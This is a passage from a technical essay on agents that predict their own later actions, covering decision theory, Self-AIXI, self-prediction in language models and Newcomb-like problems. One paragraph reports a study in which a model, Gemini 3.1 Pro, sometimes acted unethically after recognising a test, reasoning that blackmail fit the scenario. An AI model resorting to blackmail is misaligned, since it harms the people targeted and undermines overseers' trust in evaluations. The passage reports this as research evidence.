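Recording commands stops working when the damage affects the part of the system that issues them. If whisky makes the robot's legs unsteady, the record will show good commands with bad results. But if it impairs the planner's judgement, the planner will issue bad commands and the legs will carry them out correctly. The model will still correctly predict that good commands would have good results, and the search will still evaluate plans as if the planner will issue those commands.

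### Cliff walking

Random slips are an easier case, because a planner can average over them. A standard demonstration compares two learning algorithms that store a value for each action in each state instead of searching. After taking action A in state S, receiving reward R and arriving in state S′, Q-learning makes the update

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α · [ R + γ · max_a Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ],

where α controls how far each experience moves the stored value. Sarsa uses the same rule except that Q(S′, A′) replaces the maximum, where A′ is the action that it really takes next. So Q-learning values each action as if the best one will follow, and Sarsa values it by what tends to follow.

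In the *Q-learning* section of Sutton and Barto's textbook, Q-learning and Sarsa learned to cross a grid with a cliff along the bottom edge between the start and the goal. Each step lost 1 point, and a fall lost 100 and sent the walker back to the start. To keep exploring, both chose a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest route, which runs along the cliff edge, and sometimes fell off. Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid and collected more reward during training. *Temporal Difference Learning* gives the lengths of the two routes as about 13 and 17 steps.

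For a walker that never slips, the short route is better by 4 points. But eleven of its thirteen steps begin next to the cliff. A random action goes over the edge one time in four, so each of those steps has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. The chance of completing all eleven safely is 0.975¹¹, or about 76%, so roughly one attempt in four fails and loses 100 points. The longer route avoids that risk with only four extra steps.

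Sarsa accounts for the slips without representing their cause, so its values would be the same if gusts of wind caused them equally often. Sutton and Barto add that if the rate of random actions gradually fell to zero, both algorithms would eventually take the shortest route, because the agent's later actions would then be as reliable as Q-learning assumes.

The agent's behaviour depends on which later action the algorithm learns from. On the whisky grid, Langlois and Everitt also tested a version of Sarsa that learns from the action its policy would have picked next, whether or not the agent executed it. The agent trained with that version drank the whisky, while the one trained on executed actions avoided it.

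### Naive and sophisticated choice

A later self may also be able to follow a plan but no longer want to. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in the 1950s. Suppose a student gives everything after today half weight. Joining a course is worth −1 point today, the effort of studying is worth −6 tomorrow, and the benefit is worth 10 the day after. Today, joining and then studying looks worth −1 + ½ × (10 − 6) = 1. But tomorrow the effort will count in full, and studying will look worth ½ × 10 − 6 = −1, so the student will drop out.

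Economists call a student naive if they join without foreseeing this. The naive student loses the joining fee. A sophisticated student works out today what they will decide tomorrow and doesn't join. The student can do better still by changing tomorrow's decision in advance. If they promise to pay a friend 2 points if they drop out, tomorrow's choice will be between −1 for studying and −2 for dropping out. The student will study, and joining is worth 1 again.

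The naive student applies today's preferences to tomorrow's choice, as the max in Bellman's equation does. The sophisticated student replaces that max with the action that tomorrow's preferences will select. This is self-simulation because it runs tomorrow's decision procedure today, though the procedure here is only one line of arithmetic. A student who had already dropped out of four courses could predict the same choice by counting those dropouts. Recording commands would not help, because nothing interferes with the later self's commands.

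### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers usually discuss choices like the wedding invitation through Professor Procrastinate, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Holly Smith in 1978. A graduate student asks the professor to review a paper for an upcoming job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, somebody else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. The professor could write the review after agreeing, but would not.

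Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline, because declining would in fact turn out better than agreeing, while possibilists hold that the professor ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions available to the professor. Critics of possibilism point out that agreeing will bring about the worst outcome. Critics of actualism object that it lets people like the professor escape a duty by being unreliable.

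Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended actualism in a 1986 paper. Their view implies that the professor ought to say no, and also ought to say yes and then write the review. Nobody can do both, and a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) addresses this apparent contradiction. They answer that the professor ought to say no only because no review would follow a yes. If the professor did say yes and write the review, that reason would no longer hold, so the professor can do everything required.

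*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes another passage, in which they separate how to evaluate options from which set of options to compare. This distinction helps show what goes wrong in tree search. "Say yes" is a bad option, and "say yes and write" is a good one. A tree search finds the high value of the combined option but carries out only the first part, leaving the second to a later decision.

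Smith made the same point by distinguishing two senses of ability. In the first, people can do something if they will be able to take each step when its time comes. In the second, they can do it only if wanting it now would be enough to make it happen. The professor has the first kind of ability to write the review, but perhaps not the second. A planner that treats later actions as free choices treats the first kind of ability as if it were the second.

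A designer who only wants good results does not have to settle this dispute, which is about obligation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, possibilists can accept that a friend who knows the professor well should advise declining, and that the professor ought to decline given that no review would follow. A designer is in much the same position as the friend, so both views allow a planner to take account of an unreliable later self.

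### Damage, added computing power and self-modelling agents

A planner that assumes it will choose perfectly later has no reason to protect or improve its ability to choose. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that planning with Bellman's recursion can't assess damage to the agent or an increase in its computing power. The recursion keeps the same prediction model and the same sets of possible actions and observations throughout, so it can't represent the agent later predicting more accurately or having new sensors. An agent also can't use its present computing power to work out in time what it would decide with much more.

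Suppose the heating program's processor usually finds schedules that score 80 out of 100, and a faster processor would find schedules that score 95. Upgrading takes 2 points off the score, so the upgrade is worth 95 − 80 − 2 = 13. Bellman's equation values the next day at the score of the best available schedule, which is 100 with either processor, so the upgrade looks worth −2. If the program estimates that maximum by running its own search, it gets 80 in both cases, and the upgrade still looks worth −2. Similarly, a fault that cut the typical score to 40 would appear harmless.

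Hibbard's argument holds for changes to the planner's own ability to choose, but it is too broad in covering bodily damage. A planner that records its commands can learn that a broken motor doesn't respond. It might even represent its own destruction as a state in which no command yields any reward, if its experience supports that inference.

Hibbard proposes a self-modelling agent, which learns from its past how much value tends to follow each kind of action. For each past step i, the agent adds up the utility u that it has obtained from then until the present step t:

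value(i) = (uᵢ + γuᵢ₊₁ + … + γ^(t−i)uₜ) ÷ (1 − γ^(t−i+1)).

The division scales each sum up to what it would be if the record continued for ever at the same average level, so short and long records can be compared. The agent then looks for a program that best explains the sequence of actions and values, favouring simpler programs. It uses that program to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Hibbard's full definition also specifies how to compute utility from human values and excludes gains that come from changing those values.

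This agent does not look beyond its next action, so it makes no assumption about what kind of agent it will be later. If earlier upgrades led to better results, the learned program can predict that another upgrade will too. Hibbard compares this with a finding that chess programs play better as their search depth increases, and that the pattern is regular enough to estimate how well an improved program will play before anyone builds it. Making that estimate does not require predicting any of the program's moves, and Hibbard's agent likewise predicts its own success without simulating the decisions that will produce it.

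The drawback is that the agent has to learn from experience what a forward search would work out in advance. Hibbard suggests a training stage in which designers force upgrades, damage and protective actions on the agent so that it can observe their effects. Even then, there is no proof that its predictions will be accurate, and finding the best explanatory program would take more computing power than anyone could build. The agent has only short records of what follows recent events, so it may misjudge an upgrade whose benefits take a long time to appear. It cannot directly learn the effects of damage that would destroy it, because it would not survive to record them.

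## Agents that predict their own future actions

Hibbard's agent predicts only how much value will follow its next action. Other agents predict which actions they will take later, so they only have to choose the next one.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, takes this idea as far as it will go. Like AIXI, it averages over many possible environments:

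ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a).

Here h is the history so far, each ν is a candidate environment, and w(ν | h) is the weight it currently has. Environments that gave high probability to what the agent has observed gain weight. Self-AIXI also has a second average, over policies that it might itself be following:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h).

Each action the agent takes shifts the weight ω towards the policies that gave that action a high probability. The agent therefore learns about its own behaviour from its past actions, as an outside observer would.

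To value its options, the agent uses the version of Bellman's equation that weights each later action by its probability, and takes those probabilities from ζ:

Q(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + γ · Σ_(a′) ζ(a′ | hae) · Q(hae, a′) ].

Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. AIXI's formula has a max for every future step, but Self-AIXI has only one, for the present step, and uses the forecast ζ for all the others. (The original paper's formula for Q left out an update on the latest action. The version here follows the correction in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.)

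### How one-step choices can add up to a plan

Suppose a delivery robot makes the same trip every morning. Turning right earns 5 points. Turning left leads to a junction with a ramp, which earns 8 points, and stairs, which earn 0. A tree search would immediately find that the best plan is to turn left and take the ramp.

A self-predicting robot may need longer. At first it has no data about its behaviour at the junction, so it gives the ramp and the stairs a probability of ½ each. It therefore values turning left at ½ × 8 = 4 points, and turns right. This estimate is too low, because at the junction the robot would certainly choose the ramp, worth 8 points, over the stairs, worth 0. But it gets no evidence of this as long as it turns right.

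Suppose the robot turns left once by accident and then takes the ramp. If it began by treating every probability of taking the ramp as equally likely, this one observation raises its forecast from ½ to ⅔. Turning left is now worth 5.33 points, so the next morning it turns left on purpose. The forecast rises to ¾ and then to ⅘, and the value of turning left rises to 6 and then 6.4, approaching the 8 points that tree search would have found at the start. Longer plans can take more rounds, because the improvement spreads backwards from the end of the plan one decision at a time.

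A richer set of candidate policies could make the accident unnecessary. If the robot has always taken the route with the higher reward elsewhere, the policy "take the route with the highest reward" gains weight, and that policy implies taking the ramp even at a junction the robot has never visited. Catt and colleagues note that a mixture covering all computable policies can represent the evaluation and improvement of policies within itself. Some of the hypotheses behind the forecast would then amount to self-simulation. The definition of Self-AIXI doesn't require this, however, and a simple tally was enough for the robot.

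### The convergence theorem

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. For every environment μ in the class that the agent considers,

E[ V*(h) − V^S(h) ] → 0 as time goes on,

where V*(h) is the value of planning optimally from history h, V^S(h) is the value of continuing as Self-AIXI, and both use the mixture ξ to predict the world. The expectation is over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in μ.

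The proof has three steps. Since the agent's actual policy is one of the candidates in ζ, and every action provides data about it, the forecast converges to what the agent really does. Once the forecast is accurate, picking the best next action gains almost nothing over the action that ζ predicted anyway. Finally, if the expected gain from one-step improvement stays below some small number β, the expected shortfall of the whole plan stays below

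β ÷ (1 − γ(1 + α)).

For example, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, a one-step gain below 0.01 guarantees a total shortfall below about 0.18, on a scale where the best possible value is 1.

The number α comes from an assumption that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy". On average, the agent's shortfall after the worst action it could take must be at most 1 + α times its shortfall after the action it does take, and 1 + α must be less than 1/γ. The delivery robot shows why the proof needs this assumption. Suppose its mixture contains only two policies, which both turn right but differ in what they would do at the junction. One of them is the robot's own policy, but the robot can't learn which, however many mornings it turns right. No one-step change looks worthwhile, so the robot earns 5 points a day for ever instead of 8. The robot breaks the assumption because, according to its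 self-model, its shortfall would be 4 points larger after turning left than after turning right.

Catt and colleagues conjecture that the assumption holds for Self-AIXI apart from some exotic cases. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth*, nobody has shown this for any combination of policies and environments. The theorem also requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the candidates in ζ, which is awkward because that policy depends on ζ. Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that meets this requirement, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* does so using reflective oracles. These are idealised devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and they avoid contradictions by answering some questions at random.

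Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem gives no bound on how long Self-AIXI takes to converge, and it compares the two agents only from the situation Self-AIXI has already reached. If a poor forecast led Self-AIXI to waste its first thousand steps, it does not recover the reward it missed. Meulemans and colleagues also point out that Self-AIXI keeps its self-model separate from its environment model, so it does not treat itself as part of the world.

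### What the experiments tested

Self-AIXI is uncomputable, like AIXI, so in its exact form it saves no computation. Catt and colleagues tested the idea with MC-AIXI-CTW, the approximation that learned to play Pacman. That program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of an action by simulating many possible futures. Beyond the part of the tree that it has built, it normally fills in the agent's later actions at random. In the modified version, a learned self-model supplied those actions. Both versions ran 500 simulations per decision for 10,000 steps on each task. These were the average rewards per step over the last 2,000 steps:

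| Task | Random later actions | Self-predicted later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Self-prediction helped a great deal in the last three tasks and made no significant difference in the other two. Random actions do badly in a maze because simulating them makes a good route look nearly worthless. If reaching the cheese takes five correct turns with two options at each, only one random simulation in 32 gets there.

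The evidence is thin, since Catt and colleagues ran each task only once. The experiment also does not show that self-prediction can replace search, because both versions searched. The self-model added only speed, since the original program can also reach optimal performance in these tasks with more data and computing time.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

The best-known systems that combine search with a forecast of their own moves are AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go, and its successor MuZero. Given a position, AlphaZero's neural network assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates who will win. The search concentrates on the more probable moves. Training then brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's move choices, so the next search starts from a better forecast, finds better moves and provides better training data. MuZero does the same,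 but learns a model of the game instead of starting with the rules. Catt and colleagues describe such systems as, in a way, predicting their own policy improvements.

The forecast can greatly reduce the number of sequences to search. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 possible sequences of four moves, but only 81 if the forecast leaves three serious candidates per turn. The network also estimates in a single pass which move a search over hundreds of simulated continuations would select. Some of the strongest game-playing programs therefore predict their own actions without simulating themselves.

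AlphaZero still searches because the forecast can be wrong. Suppose the network gives a winning sacrifice a probability of 0.1%. The search will rarely look at it. But if it does look and finds the win, it moves its effort there, and training then raises the move's probability. Self-AIXI has no such check on its later moves. (Some chess networks now play well with no search at all, but they depend on planning that somebody did in advance.)

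### Predictor-policy incoherence

AlphaZero and Self-AIXI learn from their own actions. A model can instead learn to predict the actions of others, and people can then turn it into an agent by having it take the actions it predicts a successful agent would take. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that such an agent can behave as if somebody less competent will choose its later actions. The paper's term for this is predictor-policy incoherence.

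Their example is a game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player picks next. Everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from the records of players who pick at random. Of those who start with a diamond, a quarter win, so the share of winners who started with a diamond is

(½ × ¼) ÷ (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = ⅓.

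An agent that imitates the winners therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always picks two more diamonds, because every winner who started that way did. It would win every game if it always started with a diamond, but it usually starts with a heart because most players in its data who started with a diamond did not pick two more. It wins two thirds of its games, compared with three eighths for the random players.

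This agent underestimates its reliable later self, whereas tree search overestimates Professor Procrastinate's unreliable one. A larger model or more records of the same players would not help, because the model already predicts those players perfectly.

What does help is retraining the model on its own games. By Bayes' rule, imitating the winners changes the probability of action a in state s to

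π_new(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(win | s, a) ÷ P(win | s),

so actions that lead to more wins than average become more likely. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond goes from ½ to ⅓ in the first round, because the data still come from random players. After that the agent's own reliability begins to count, and the probability rises to ½, ⅔ and ⅘, passing 99% in the ninth round.

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy whenever there are finitely many states, actions and steps, the only reward is winning or losing at the end, and the starting policy gives every action some chance in every state. They measure incoherence by how far the policy would change if it imitated its own winners, adding up the difference over all states:

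κ(π) = Σ_s D_KL( π(· | s, win) ‖ π(· | s) ).

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Repeated retraining brings κ to zero in the limit. The theorem assumes exact probabilities in every round, but a real model learns from a limited sample, which may not include a rare but excellent plan.

The experiments used small versions of the Decision Transformer, a neural network that generates actions given a desired result. Douglas and colleagues trained one on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, set a win as the desired result, and had it play against random opponents. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first. This rose to 0.82 after one round of retraining on 10,000 of its own games, and to 0.83 after a second round. Its score when moving second rose from 0.62 to 0.68,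 even though it had moved first in all the retraining games. The measured incoherence did not fall steadily, but the theory predicts a fall only in the limit. A perfect player beats a random one nearly every time, so the model was still well short of perfect play after two rounds.

In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues studied a related failure called auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats its own actions as evidence of knowledge it lacks. They trained a model on examples of experts opening padlocks with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting every time, while the other five had random correct settings that the experts knew but the model did not. Because the experts always set those five correctly, the model learned to expect success after any setting, including its own guesses. Retraining the model on its own attempts cut their measure of this delusion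 from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because it still did not know the code, but its forecast of its own success became much more accurate.

### Language models as self-predictors

Developers first train language models to predict other people's text, then train them further on the models' own outputs. Douglas and colleagues suggest that this later training may work partly by reducing both failures, but they did not test this on full-scale language models.

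*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, an essay from the MATS research programme, argues that an LLM's agency may consist entirely of prediction. It defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor believes it. For example, believing "I grab that glass of water" leads the predictor to grab it. The essay defines a goal as a belief that is probable and depends on the predictor's actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because, although probable, it does not depend on those actions.

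The essay's main evidence is a study of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in which the model often recognised that a scenario was an artificial test and still sometimes acted unethically. In one case it reasoned that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay interprets this behaviour as producing the most coherent continuation instead of pursuing a stable preference. This interpretation is reasonable, but a model with stable preferences could behave the same way if it concluded that nothing real was at stake.

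The essay acknowledges a gap in the definitions. Future Olympic champions pursue a medal for years while thinking they are unlikely to win it, so by these definitions the medal is not their goal. The essay suggests that a strong built-in bias towards a belief could function as a long-term goal, but it has no full mathematical model of this yet. In the discussion of *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a commenter argues that treating actions as predictions would run into the same constraints as reinforcement learning. The delivery robot is a simple example of such a constraint, because information about the ramp has to travel back to the decision to turn left whether that decision is called an action or a prediction.

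### How well language models predict themselves

In one sense, a language model always predicts its own next action, because it generates each word by sampling from its own predictions. Predicting its later actions without first carrying them out is harder.

Models have some ability to predict their own output over short stretches. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, asked models which word would come at a given position, from first to tenth, in an answer they had not yet written. They forbade written reasoning so that a model could not draft the answer and count. Models got between 38% and 60% right. Across all the tasks in the study, models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them. But as with *Looking Inward*, this may only mean that a model resembles itself more than it resembles other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness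 in Large Language Models* argues that a model has privileged access to its own learned abstractions, but that these results do not show explicit awareness of how it processes information. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no privileged access. Training two small models on data about their own behaviour made them better at predicting it, but each predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

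Forecasts of general tendencies are much less accurate. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the replies with their measured behaviour. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. Asking instead what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28, so the models seem to rely more on beliefs about AI assistants in general than on knowledge of themselves. Larger models were not detectably better. Training models on records of their own behaviour helped in narrow cases, but it also changed that behaviour, so a model partly learned to describe how it behaved before the training. Dewey's planner had the same problem when a better self-model changed its choices and made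 its old predictions outdated.

A planner's most useful forecast is often whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete half of them. All the models overestimated their chances, even after seeing their own failures. Their decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given those estimates, so their losses came from the bad forecasts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

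Coding agents show the same optimism on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software problems and asked them to estimate the probability of success at several stages. Before starting work, Gemini 3 Pro gave an average estimate of 99%, but it solved 22% of the problems. Estimates were still too high when models reviewed a finished solution. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success against an actual 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

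Predicting what will happen in the world is a separate skill, and it can be just as unreliable. In *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), models imagined the result of each possible action in a simulated household before choosing one. Despite the paper's title, this is action-conditioned prediction, because the models did not predict their own later choices. Showing them the true results raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, while their own imagined results made almost no difference. Over whole tasks, however, imagining results raised one model's success rate from 81% to 90%, though reminding it of what it had already seen was enough to produce two thirds of that gain. Some of the benefit that people attribute to simulation may therefore come from a model restating what it already knows.

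### Computation saved and accuracy lost

Forecasting later actions instead of searching over them is only worthwhile if the forecasts are accurate enough to rank the present options correctly. The delivery robot turns left when it puts its chance of taking the ramp above ⅝. It would in fact always take the ramp, so an estimate of 0.7 leads to the same choice as a perfect one, but an estimate of 0.6 makes it lose 3 points every morning. Overconfidence can also cause losses. A model that puts its chance of completing a $1 contract at 70%, when the true figure is 40%, will accept the contract and lose 20 cents on average.

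## Worlds that contain copies or predictors of the agent

A planner may have to predict its own later actions because its plan depends on them. The case for a self-model is strongest when other parts of the world also depend on how the planner decides. For example, a copy of the same program may face the same choice, or somebody may forecast what the program will do and act on the forecast.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

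In the prisoner's dilemma, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In the twin version, the other player is a copy of the agent, or something very like it. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability q. Then

value of cooperating = 3q + 0 · (1 − q) = 3q,

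value of defecting = 1 · q + 5 · (1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating earns more on average when q, the chance that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, is above 5/7, or about 71%. With an exact copy, q is 1, so cooperating earns 3 points and defecting earns 1. If the other player is a stranger who matches the agent half the time, defecting earns an average of 3 points and cooperating earns 1.5.

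This calculation follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence about everything correlated with it. Causal decision theorists reply that an agent should count only what its choice causes, and that its choice does not affect the twin's. If the twin cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p points and defecting 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p points, whatever p is. Causal decision theorists can accept that agents who cooperate with their copies usually end up with more points. On their view, those agents were lucky to have cooperative twins, and each would have got 2 points more by defecting.

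The two theories agree that a programmer writing the code for both copies should make them cooperate, because choosing the code causes both decisions. They disagree only about what a copy should do once it is running.

Evidential reasoning requires a value for q, but the agent doesn't have to simulate itself or its twin to get one. If pairs of copies made matching choices in 95 of their last 100 games, the agent can estimate q from that record.

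### Universes that contain the agent

Meulemans and colleagues show how an agent could learn about this correlation from experience. Their embedded Bayesian agent considers many possible universes. Each universe λ includes the agent, so it gives probabilities for what the agent will do as well as for what it will perceive. The agent assigns each universe a weight w. To evaluate action a after history h, it first updates the weights as if it had taken the action, then predicts the next percept e:

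w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) ÷ ρ(a | h),

ρ(e | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a),

where ρ(a | h) is the weighted average of the probabilities that the universes give to the action.

Suppose there are two equally likely universes. In one, players of the agent's type cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other they cooperate 10% of the time. Within each universe the players choose independently. If the agent considers cooperating, the probability of the cooperative universe rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the twin cooperates rises from 50% to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the agent considers defecting, that chance falls to 18%. So q is 0.82, which makes cooperating worth 2.46 points and defecting 1.72. Neither player influences the other. Their choices are correlated because they share something the agent is uncertain about, such as code or training.

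The agent still treats its present action as a free choice, but what it learns from taking that action depends on the action's probability in each universe, λ(a | h). A causal version of the agent would update the weights only on percepts and would defect. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent behaves exactly like one outside its environment if its initial beliefs about its own policy are independent of its other beliefs.

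In another of their examples, two identical agents, initially unaware that they are identical, play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so neither has reason to build a reputation. Each starts with some probability α that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same pool. With these payoffs, cooperating is better once the probability of facing a copy exceeds one half.

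Suppose α is 10%. Against a constant defector, suppose 2% of the policies in the pool defect forever, and half of the others still defecting stop in each round. Both agents begin by defecting. A copy is certain to match the agent's moves, but only about 8% of unrelated policies would still be defecting after four rounds. The probability of facing a copy is therefore 44% after three rounds and 58% after four. Both agents cooperate from the fifth round on. If α had been below about 2%, they would have defected forever.

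An agent with no self-model can also cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues describe one that stands outside its environment and assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the environment copies its action. It starts cooperating under the same condition, although it wrongly believes that its choice causes the other player's. They consider this hypothesis ad hoc, whereas a preference for simple hypotheses favours a universe with two identical agents, because it takes less code to describe than one with two different agents. That is a good reason to prefer the embedded agent's beliefs, but it doesn't show that cooperation requires them.

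### Grain of truth and embedded equilibria

The agent's predictions can become accurate only if it did not rule out the truth at the start. Meulemans and colleagues require a grain of truth, meaning that for some fixed C above zero, the agent's mixture ρ gives every finite history at least C times its true probability. The mixture meets this condition if it includes the true universe with any positive weight. Under this condition, the agent's predictions about the whole future converge to the true probabilities, even if the other agents are learning and changing.

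The condition is hard to meet because the true universe includes the agent, whose policy depends on its list of universes. Suppose two agents each keep a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent's real policy is missing from the second agent's list, the second can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and perhaps its policy, which may now be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may change the first agent's policy in turn, and so on.

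If the condition holds, an equilibrium can describe how such agents end up treating each other. In a Nash equilibrium, the usual solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict everything that happens, though they may be wrong about what would have happened after actions that nobody takes. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to judge those untaken actions by a shared standard that accounts for how their policies are related. Mutual cooperation between twins is an embedded equilibrium but never a Nash equilibrium.

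The main convergence theorem covers games that repeat forever, in which the agents see each other's moves and know their own payoffs. It assumes that the agents have a grain of truth and give every possible history positive probability. Then for any margin ε > 0, there is a time after which the agents are within ε of a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability above 1 − ε. If they all start with the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium.

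However, the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the example of the identical agents, permanent defection and permanent cooperation both satisfy it, and the initial value of α determines which occurs. The guarantee is even weaker when agents also have to learn their rewards and see only part of what happens. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs. For example, an agent that is sure that leaving its usual route would be a disaster never leaves it, so it never finds out that it was wrong.

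### Reflective oracles

Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to show that an agent can have a grain of truth about universes containing agents like itself. These idealised devices also solve this problem for Self-AIXI. Any program can query a reflective oracle about whether a program M, given input h, outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if M itself queries the oracle.

The oracle can avoid contradictions because it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals p. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. The oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability.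 The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that an oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

An agent can use the oracle to find a probability by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above ½, then whether it is above ¼ or ¾, depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range about a thousandth wide. This lets the agent average the predictions of all programs that consult the oracle. The averaging procedure and an agent that plans with it are also programs that consult the oracle, so universes containing such agents are already on the agent's list, which provides the grain of truth.

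The agent gets the answers from the oracle, so it never runs a copy of itself. This shows that agents can model themselves and each other without contradiction, but not that a real machine could do it. A computer program can at best make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the oracle's answer, with no way to tell when they have settled. The oracle also has to give made-up probabilities for programs that never finish. Meulemans and colleagues therefore construct a second oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which leaves these programs out of its predictions. Agents using it can query it only a limited number of times per action, so they can only approximate the best plan.

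### Self-trust

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, uses a reflective oracle to build an agent that, like Self-AIXI, models its actions and percepts together but chooses only its next action. Such an agent can notice when it will lose control of itself. In Wyeth's example, a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, while an agent that predicts its own conduct can learn to stay out.

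Wyeth's "sink or swim" example shows the drawback. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. A tree search would choose to jump in and swim. An agent that is unsure what it would do may stay on the beach for ever, just as the delivery robot may never learn that it would take the ramp.

Wyeth tried to prove that self-trust solves this problem. Under the proposed theorem, an agent in a deterministic environment will do nearly as well as the best possible plan if it is sufficiently confident that it will keep following its own decision rule. After publishing the proof, Wyeth found a gap in it and now thinks the theorem is probably false as stated, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take.

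In the island example, suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its rule, and the rule is to stay on the beach. Jumping would break the rule, so when the agent considers jumping, it has to discard the 99% hypothesis and rely on the hypotheses that make up the other 1%. If those predict that it would sink, the agent stays on the beach, as the rule requires. The agent is right to trust that it follows its rule, but it can't use that belief to predict what it would do in the water.

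Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent that plans any fixed number of steps ahead, and predicts its own actions after that, may never find the best policy, even with a grain of truth. Their proof uses a specially chosen environment and measure of simplicity. The result also covers Self-AIXI, so it refutes the conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic cases would break the assumption behind their convergence theorem. Agents that plan further ahead as time passes avoid the problem.

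### Reinforcement learners in Newcomb-like problems

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies how ordinary learning algorithms behave in problems like this. The algorithms store a value for each action, as Q-learning does, and have no model of themselves or of the predictor.

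In their version, the predictor knows the agent's policy, which is to take one box with probability x. With smaller prizes, taking one box earns 10x on average and taking both earns 10x + 5. Taking both is always better by 5, so a learner that keeps trying both actions comes to prefer it. But the average reward of the whole policy is

x · 10x + (1 − x) · (10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box. The learner ends up with 5 points when it could have had 10.

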